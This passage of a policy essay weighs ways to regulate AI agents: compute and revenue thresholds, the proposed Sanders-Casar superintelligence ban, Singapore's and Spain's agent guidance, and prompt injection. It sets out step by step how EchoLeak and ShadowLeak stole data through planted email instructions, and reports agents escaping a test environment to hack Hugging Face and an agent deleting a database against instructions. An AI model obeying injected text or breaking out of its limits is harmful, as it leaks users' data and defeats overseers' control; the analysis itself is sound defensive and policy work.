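| Supermarket chain, $30 billion revenue, in-house agents on rented models | None | None |

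The supermarket has no duties, despite its revenue, because it has not trained a frontier model.

When the twelve-person firm rents its model, the model runs on a large developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse and close the account. The developer's legal duties, however, concern catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an agent sends a letting agency's tenant files to a stranger or empties the agency's bank account, the harm falls far below that threshold. The developer's published framework may not mention such losses.

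With an open-weight model, the original developer cannot see what the firm does or cut off its access. Fine-tuning may also remove the model's original safeguards. Even if the firm gives its agent the same tools as before, no company in the chain now has both a legal duty to monitor the agent and the means to do so.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find evasion less concerning than the objection that dangerous abilities might spread so far that models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They accept that this could happen, but reply that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own. A different company-based rule could cover the dangerous lesser models if only a manageable number of firms made them, though they doubt that this would last. They warn that strict limits on who may use or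 possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They favour large investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but concede that they have no "very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks.

The reply is candid, but it deals mainly with mass-casualty weapons. Fraud and data theft through small firms' agents don't depend on dangerous abilities spreading, since those firms can already rent capable models. In those cases, the email account and payment method are often easier to regulate than the model, because an agent can connect to them only if a mail company or bank allows it.

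Developers cannot easily escape size-based rules by redesigning a product, because a redesign does not change their revenue. Risk can still move to other companies. A large developer could sell access to its model and let independent start-ups build the agents with the most sensitive connections. The developer would keep its own duties, but nobody would have to assess the finished agents.

### A ban triggered by one trait

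The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to companies of every size. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026, and the Senate version is S. 5493. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

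According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban two kinds of system: those that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and those able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which a summary of the bill defines as those trained using 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

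The definition of superintelligence appears to have narrowed during drafting. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a developer would have had to consider what a better scaffold might add to its model.

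The bill's third and broadest trigger is a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, starting with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason, a libertarian magazine, explained in November 2026 that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of the six, including for in-house use.

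*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Stan reports that the bill's summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

All four are abilities, and none of them describes a deployment. Each nevertheless depends on access before it can do any harm:

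| Ability | What a deployed system would also need |
|---|---|
| Automating or speeding up AI research | Chips, training software and permission to start experiments |
| Hacking into computers | A network connection and a way to run code |
| Subverting shutdown commands | Some control over the process that runs it, or over the people in charge |
| Changing its own functions | Write access to its parameters or its scaffold |

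A legal test for these traits would therefore have to specify which items in the right-hand column the tester must supply.

### Anthropic's research as a test case

Of the listed abilities, AI's ability to do AI research has the most evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes it as an especially consequential area to watch. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research.

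Turning that estimate into a legal finding takes several steps. Call the earlier pace of improvement 1 and the new pace 2. Suppose AI accounts for a share s of the increase. Without that added help, the pace would have been 2 − s, so AI multiplied it by

2 / (2 − s)

If s is just over half, the multiplier is about 1.3. If s is 0.8, it is about 1.7, and it reaches 2 only if AI accounts for the whole increase. These figures exclude any help AI gave in the earlier period, so the full effect is probably larger. A court would have to decide whether making progress a third or two-thirds faster means "greatly" accelerating it. METR also measured how quickly the models improved, which is related to the speed of research but not the same.

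"Automate" is no easier to apply. It could mean doing all AI research without people, and METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has a system that can do this. It could also mean automating any part of the research, which programs without a language model have done for years by trying thousands of training settings and keeping the best.

The estimate is about a company, but the bill would ban systems. Anthropic's pace depends on its researchers, chips and scaffolds as well as its models. If a court still attributed the acceleration to a model, the model would have that trait for every customer who used it. A letting agency that used it to answer a roofer's emails would then possess and deploy a banned system, even though the agency has never trained a model and has no means to.

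Outsiders would also struggle to check the facts. METR had access to internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. It also matters whether a rule counts expected abilities or only observed ones. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The bill's phrase "could lead to" leaves similar room for argument over forecasts.

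A deployment-based version of this rule would cover any company that lets AI systems design and launch training experiments without a person approving each one. Inspectors could check the permission settings and computing logs, and the letting agency would fall outside the rule. A laboratory could avoid the rule by having someone approve every experiment without reviewing it, so the rule would need to specify what the reviewer must understand and how long a review should take. That is difficult, but easier than measuring how fast research would have gone without AI.

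### Why the sponsors chose abilities

Sanders and Casar want the law to apply before a dangerous system reaches anyone. Sanders argued in the September announcement that AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control. The announcement also quotes the companies' promises to halt development if safety fell behind, including one from Anthropic in 2023, and accuses the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. Some of the companies' employees agree. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, told supporters of the bill that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change for the foreseeable future.

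Their best evidence is an intrusion in which OpenAI's agents, more than a thousand of them according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had meant to give them that access, so a rule on the features a company chooses to provide might not have applied. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The agents' ability clearly mattered, but the incident also supports stricter security duties for laboratories, which a law could impose without deciding whether the agents had a forbidden trait.

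Critics reply that the list would ban products already on sale. Reason cites the sponsors' own press release, in which they say that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so on that description the bill would outlaw current frontier systems. Its criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison in some cases, cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Some supporters might welcome a ban on current systems, but it fits poorly with the bill's plan for a temporary pause followed by charters, which implies that companies may eventually continue working on advanced AI.

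Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected to the plan when Sanders and Casar announced it (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). He supports a federal AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but considers a permanent ban by one country excessive. His objection is to the duty, so better definitions of the traits would not answer it.

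Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose system clearly exhibits highly dangerous capabilities, provided that legislators draft the rule cautiously while experts still disagree about the evidence. A vague ability trigger does less damage if it leads to a report than if it leads to prison. A developer unsure whether its model "greatly" accelerates research could disclose its data and let a regulator judge, whereas a ban would give it a reason not to measure the effect.

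In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called it a priority for the next Congress and suggested that it might win Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

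## Singapore's framework for agents, based on access and autonomy

Singapore's government has published guidance that grades an AI agent by what an organisation lets it do and how closely people supervise it, regardless of the size of the model or its developer. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in Davos on 22 January 2026. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. According to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the guidance is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they develop them in-house or use another company's. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

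The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* notes that Singapore has no AI-specific law, although its data protection act applies when a system handles personal data. The framework's grades therefore trigger no legal obligations, but a legislature could write a law in which they do.

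### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA describes agents on two axes. The first, action-space, depends on which tools an agent has and what it is permitted to do with them. IMDA also calls this the agent's "capabilities", which is confusing, because a weak model and a strong one with the same tools and permissions have the same action-space.

An agent has the smallest action-space when all its tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they cannot affect any other system. Access to the organisation's internal systems, such as its databases, enlarges the action-space, and access to services that other companies run enlarges it further. The action-space also depends on permissions, since an agent may be able to read from a system but not write to it. These distinctions do not always produce a single ranking. For example, an agent that edits the payroll uses only internal systems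 but can do more damage than one that reads public web pages, which are external. A law that set a threshold based on action-space would have to specify which of the two ranks higher.

Some agents operate a computer and browser by clicking, scrolling and typing. They can do anything a person could do with the same machine, and IMDA notes that this greatly increases their access. A provider that replaced an email connector with a logged-in browser to escape a law on connectors would therefore move its assistant up this scale.

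Autonomy, the second axis, depends partly on instructions. An agent may have to follow a detailed procedure or may use its own judgment. It also depends on how much people are involved, for which IMDA gives four levels:

- A person reviews and approves every action.
- The person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment.
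- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example before deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- The agent works without approval while a person observes, and the organisation may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA illustrates both axes with four versions of a software engineering agent, all of which could run on the same model. The most restricted version can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read any of them, and it cannot write to files or use the web. A version with more autonomy and a similarly small action-space can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot change files or contact outside systems. A version with a large action-space and little autonomy can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. The least restricted version browses the web,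 writes code, runs tests and deploys new features independently.

### Risk factors and controls

IMDA lists nine factors for judging a proposed use. Some affect how severe a failure would be, and others affect how likely it is. Access to external systems affects both, because an agent can leak data to an outside service or pick up an attacker's instructions from one. IMDA sets out its controls separately, and the table matches each factor with the most directly relevant ones.

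| Factor | Example of higher risk | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Executing financial transactions, compared with summarising internal meetings | A different use, or conventional software with fixed rules |
| Sensitive data | Access to customers' personal data, especially with persistent memory | Minimum data access; users type in passwords themselves |
| External systems | Browsing web pages that anyone can write | A list of trusted servers; isolated environments for running code |
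| Scope of actions | Writing to a database, or operating a whole computer | Read-only permissions; blocks on tools the task does not need |
| Reversibility | Emailing people outside the organisation, compared with scheduling a meeting | Human approval before the action |
| Autonomy | Choosing every step of the work | A set procedure built into the software |
| Task complexity | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy | Tests of the whole workflow; a log of the agent's plan |
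| Outside provider | A vendor that reveals little about how its agent works | Contract terms and access logs, or a narrower use |
| System complexity | Several agents that hand work to one another | Structured messages between agents; tests of the agents together |

Where possible, IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software over instructions in a prompt. A model may not follow an instruction to avoid a tool, but an access control can block the call whatever the model outputs. Such limits would also be easier to regulate, since an inspector can read a permission setting but cannot easily tell how often a model will follow an instruction.

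None of the nine factors is the model's capability. This omission matters little to a firm choosing among similar rented models, but it matters more when a model can hack past its limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Grades based on the permissions OpenAI intended would have understated that risk.

If the framework became law, human approval would be the easiest control to fake, as it would be for a laboratory's training experiments. IMDA warns of automation bias, in which reviewers come to trust a reliable system too much. It suggests that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, and a regulator could ask for both figures. A low rejection rate might mean that the agent works well, but approvals that take two seconds each would be hard to defend.

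### How companies have used it

The framework's case studies show that companies can grade agents by their actions. Dayos, a business software company, built an agent for its internal IT requests and scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into a tier where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its ticketing software, but it gives no error rates.

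Permissions can change far more often than a regulator could reclassify a product. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, doesn't need approval to read files. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Users can also loosen the default settings for low-risk projects to avoid constant requests. A law could grade products by the widest permissions they allow, but CodeBuddy would then get the same grade however cautiously a customer used it.

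The case studies also show how much freedom a voluntary framework leaves organisations. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them as much company information as possible to help them coordinate work between teams. This is hard to reconcile with IMDA's advice to give each agent the least access it needs. The company was stricter with its first agent for outsiders, which has its own selected data and receives messages only after an employee has checked them. Under a binding rule, someone would have to decide whether the 26 internal agents complied, but for now each organisation judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

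These accounts, which come from the companies themselves, are evidence of adoption but do not show that the framework has reduced accidents. The government is also testing agents with Google. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo called the framework "not a complete solution".

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a harder case because people install it themselves. It is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that users command through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and became popular because it could use local files, remember past work and add functions through downloadable "skills". IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies the framework to it, drawing on the experience of government agencies and companies including Grab and Microsoft.

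By default, OpenClaw has all the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file the user can, including the stored keys and login sessions it uses to act on the user's behalf. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets the same access. By late April 2026, one vulnerability database listed more than 400 flaws in OpenClaw and rated more than 100 of them high in severity. Security researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, on 1 February, and had found 824 by 16 February.

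IMDA advises companies not to use the open-source version in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions. IMDA also advises against installing it on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data, and recommends a dedicated machine or a separate cloud instance instead. It warns against creating one "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. Using several agents with narrow roles, such as calendar or coding, would limit what an attacker gains by hijacking one. A person should approve high-stakes actions before the agent takes them, and the agent should be unable to change its own kill switch or logs.

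Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) repeated much of this on 28 May. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) has separate lists of advice for individuals and organisations, and the organisations' list is longer and more technical. This is reasonable, since few people at home will route an agent's traffic through a proxy server, but it also means that the users with the fewest safeguards get the least demanding advice.

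### Whom a binding rule would reach

Suppose a law required human approval before any AI agent could send a message from a user's account. The manager of the letting agency downloads OpenClaw, connects it to the agency's mailbox, runs it on an open-weight model and turns off the approval step. OpenClaw's maintainers have sold nothing and do not control the agency's copy. A law could make them ship it with approvals switched on, but anyone can edit the code. The model's developer published the parameters and does not know who runs them. That leaves the agency, which a regulator could fine, but the regulator would probably learn of the agent only after something went wrong. If the manager did the same at home with a private mailbox, the AI Act's definition of a deployer would not cover the manager.

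Renting the model would involve another company. IMDA notes that OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, for its reasoning and may send that model users' messages and files. The model provider could therefore see that the agent was handling email, but could not tell from the requests whether a person had approved each message before it went out. IMDA treats this data sharing as a privacy risk, and a duty to inspect the data more closely would increase that risk.

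Sceptics conclude that scaffolds are too simple to regulate. A programmer can write a basic one in a few hundred lines, and a skill may be little more than a page of instructions. Neither needs a data centre that inspectors could look for, and if one program were banned, its users would switch to a copy. CSA already lists variants of OpenClaw, including NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw. On this view, a law on scaffolds would burden the companies that sell finished agents, while everyone else could still build the same thing.

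The argument is right about the program, but even a homemade agent needs accounts, and the companies that run mail and messaging services can set conditions on access to them. Much of IMDA's practical advice depends on those companies. IMDA recommends giving agents separate accounts and credentials that expire quickly, and it suggests using the messaging platform's permissions to restrict who can give OpenClaw orders in a shared channel. It also concedes that users can limit an agent's actions within an application only if the application offers such settings.

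That concession suggests a different kind of feature rule. The law could require large email, messaging and storage services to offer logins made for agents, with access to a single folder or permission to draft but not send, and to let users cancel those logins immediately. The letting agency's homemade agent would then face the same limits as a commercial one. Rules could also apply to the marketplaces that distribute skills and the cloud companies that host agents. China's OpenClaw guidance of March 2026, which IMDA cites, addresses cloud providers as well as users and developers.

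An agent can avoid the special login by working through the user's own browser, because it then looks like the user to the mail company. The company could ask for a fresh confirmation before any unusual action, whether by a person or an agent, but users would tire of it. The rule would also give large platforms an excuse to shut out independent agents that compete with their own. Some access doesn't pass through a service. If OpenClaw deletes the files on its owner's laptop, for example, only the maker of the operating system is in a position to stop it.

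### European data-protection regulators

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives similar advice, based on a binding law it enforces, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, however it does so. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026) explains what that law implies for agents. An agent's features affect what the organisation must do to comply. A letting agency with twelve employees is covered, even though it would fall below any compute or revenue threshold.

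The AEPD wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent has separately for each purpose, since one agent may serve several. It recommends a whitelist of the services that an agent may call. It also sets out the "Rule of 2", a minimum safeguard that security engineers adapted from web browsers. An agent should not combine all three of the following without further protection:

1. It processes content that nobody has checked.
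2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It acts automatically.

An agent that answers email by itself can easily have all three. The letting agency could require a person to approve each reply, accept messages only from sources it can verify, or keep tenants' data out of the agent's reach. But the mailbox itself contains tenants' data, and the agency cannot choose who writes to it, so in practice it would rely on approvals.

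The Rule of 2 comes closest of all this official advice to a usable legal trigger. It depends on three facts that a company can know when it designs the product, and the company could not avoid it by giving an assistant a browser instead of a connector. Legislators would still have to define "sensitive" and say what counts as supervision. The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point for security, not as a test of compliance with the GDPR, which also requires, for example, that an agent use no more personal data than it needs.

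The AEPD's references include the Singapore framework, and its list of actions that need approval closely follows IMDA's, down to the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median, so its agreement with Singapore is not independent confirmation. The overlap does show that the framework influenced a regulator with enforcement powers within weeks of its launch. Other data-protection authorities have taken up the subject. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a similar analysis before Spain's, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports a later note from France's CNIL.

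The February guidance leaves out agents that people use at home. The AEPD covered these on 27 October in a ten-point guide for individuals. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) led with the guide's advice not to give agents permanent authorisations. AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* suggests letting an agent read but not modify or delete, and giving it access to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account. According to Hennis' *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (2026), the guide also lists what providers should offer, including confirmation before high-impact actions, a record of activity and a way to stop the agent immediately.

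Two of the guide's recommendations conflict for self-assembled agents. The AEPD recommends choosing services with an identifiable company behind them and preferring assistants that process data on the user's own device. An agent like OpenClaw running a local open-weight model meets the recommendation on local processing better than most commercial products, but there is no company behind the finished agent to provide the record of activity or the stop button.

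## External connectors: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The AEPD's Rule of 2 warns against an agent that reads unchecked content, can access sensitive information and acts automatically. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, combined all three. It answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant emails, documents and other company content and passing them to a language model. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal that content by sending the employee one email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

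Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025 and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI product, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Someone running an agent like OpenClaw on their own machine would have to install such a fix themselves.

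### How the data left

The data moved in four steps:

1. An outsider's email arrived in the employee's mailbox, containing text meant as instructions to an AI system.
2. Copilot retrieved the email while answering the employee.
3. The model followed the text and gathered other company content that Copilot could reach.
4. The product sent a request to an outside server, with the stolen content encoded in it, and the attacker could read that request.

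Microsoft had built Copilot to respect strict permissions, but these did not help, because the outsider's text made Copilot use the employee's own access. The researchers objected that an "underprivileged email" should have no influence over privileged data.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it, and there is no evidence of victims.

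### Why models obey what they read

Both attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI system will read while working for somebody else. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the system joins everything it receives, including the user's request and the emails it retrieves, into one sequence of tokens, so the model cannot reliably tell which parts came from its user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the person using the model tries to get round its safeguards.

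An attacker can repeat an indirect injection with little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, and every agent that follows the instruction while summarising an inbox will forward the messages.

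### Three features and eight configurations

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 cases of data theft that exploited this combination, in products including ChatGPT, Slack, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that sent the data out. Those fixes are good evidence that the combination causes the harm, because the known attacks stopped working even though the products still read untrusted text and private data.

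Data theft by this method is therefore one case where multiplying risk factors is correct. Let u, p and s each be 1 if a product has untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out, and 0 if it does not. An injected instruction can steal data only if

u × p × s = 1

Other harms do not fit this formula. The AI system that deleted a user's database against instructions, for example, had no attacker directing it.

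Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in one session should not operate without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

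Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it also covers changing state, for example by altering a file, a booking or an account. In one scenario from a public hacking contest, an injected instruction makes an email agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though no data has left the mailbox.

Three features that can each be present or absent give eight configurations. The table shows what each might look like at the letting agency.

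| Untrusted input | Private data | Sends out or changes things | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Chat window that polishes adverts written by staff |
| Yes | No | No | Tool that summarises contractors' brochures |
| No | Yes | No | Search tool for records that staff wrote |
| No | No | Yes | Agent that posts finished adverts on a property site |
| Yes | Yes | No | Assistant that summarises the inbox and has no route out |
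| Yes | No | Yes | Web research agent with no agency logins |
| No | Yes | Yes | Agent that reads the rent ledger and emails reminders, but never reads replies |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Assistant that reads the inbox and answers by itself |

A law triggered by access to private data would cover four of the eight, including the harmless search tool, while a law triggered by all three features would cover only the last.

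### What a law on the full combination would catch

The last configuration is also the most useful email assistant, so a ban would end automatic replies at the letting agency. It would also prohibit customer-service agents that look up an account and answer the customer, and coding agents that read public bug reports, have access to private code and can publish changes. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that supplied all three features in one tool.

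Switching to a logged-in browser would not avoid this law or the AEPD's rule, but EchoLeak exposes a harder problem with the third feature. A lawyer reviewing Copilot in 2024 would probably have put it in the row for products that summarise mail and have no route out. The route out was a side effect of how Copilot handled its output, and it took security researchers to find it. A law covering only products designed to send messages would have missed the flaw. Extending it to any route by which data could leave would make it much broader, since Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image, calling another program's interface or offering a link for the user to click. Most assistants connected to the internet can do at least one of these, so firms would need a security test to find out whether the law applied to them.

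Licensing would cover far more companies than the EU's systemic-risk duties do. Nearly every company that adds an AI assistant to a mail program, help desk or code editor would need a licence, and the understaffed AI Office could not examine them all.

A lighter duty is more practical. The law could leave the combination legal but require the product, by default, to remove one feature or ask a person before it acts. As with the AEPD's rule, the letting agency would in practice rely on approvals. Meta's version would also let an email agent write to trusted recipients without approval. But every tenant is a known correspondent, so a tenant who planted instructions in an email might receive a neighbour's bank details even if the assistant could write only to known correspondents. A person checking the draft would have a fair chance of noticing the problem.

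### How often injections succeed

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions. This rate varies widely with the model, the setting and the number of attempts.

In a 2025 contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents built on 22 models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect injections breached confidentiality 29.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for attacks typed directly to the agent. On a selected set of attacks, most models broke nearly every rule tested within 10 tries.

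Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later contest that used only indirect attacks. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

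Those figures are an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single exchange with the agent, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which is seldom true of real attackers. But a real attacker can try repeatedly, and successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, even against the strongest models.

Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each try were independent. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the contest, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time against one strong attack, 33.6% against 10 and 63% against 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in 10 tries and 99% in 100. The lower measured figures suggest that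 some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail after a few tries.

By September 2026, the lowest failure rate on a newer version of that benchmark was far lower. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on the first try and 1.0% within 15 tries. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 tries, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. At a first-try failure rate of 0.1%, the email sent to a thousand inboxes would still compromise about one agent on average.

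Broader tests in autumn 2026 found higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks across several model families, found that 19.6% of attacks compromised the agent according to an AI judge, or 15.4% according to a fixed check. Models openly refused the injected instruction in no more than 1% of runs.

### Whether stronger models resist better

If more capable models reliably ignored injected instructions, governments could rely on rules about models and leave connectors alone. Some evidence suggests that more capable models do ignore them more often. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork. Three small open-weight models followed the injections 84% to 90% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed them 55.8% of the time, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Sonnet 5 only 10.7%. Sonnet 5 followed 2% of the injections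 aimed at stealing data. In the 2026 contest, Anthropic's largest Claude 4.5 model also resisted injections better than the two smaller ones.

Across companies the relationship nearly disappears. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which is not statistically significant with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

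Anthropic's own tests show the same thing within one company. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in two settings, with the company's top tier of models first. In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, which it had also trained on. In the browser tests, attackers had 10 tries at each of 110 scenarios.

| Model | Coding, no injection detectors | Coding, with detectors | Browser, no extra safeguards | Browser, full safeguards |
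|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

Before Anthropic added its other safeguards, Sonnet 5, a lower-tier model, resisted prompt injections best in both settings. Simula's outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, had already noted that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser restrictions, was a stronger model, but that it and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections.

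The Fable 5.1 coding figure is also misleading about the model itself. Anthropic's product sends some requests that might involve hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in that test came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the hacking filter had let these requests through, so they may have been easier to handle. A regulator that examined only Fable 5.1 would have approved the product without examining the model through which the attacks succeeded.

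The deployment setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success over 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

A capability threshold would also miss the small models that obeyed most of the injections. They are far below any frontier threshold, and they are the ones a small firm can run on its own computer. Better models also help attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models were better at rewording an injection to avoid suspicion, and its researchers believe this skill goes along with other hacking skills.

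The best argument against restricting the combination is in the table's browser column. Anthropic's full safeguards add detectors that inspect incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and with both running, attackers almost never succeeded. If other companies matched that result, a legal limit on the combination would remove useful products to prevent an attack that rarely worked. The law could avoid this by exempting products that pass an independent injection test.

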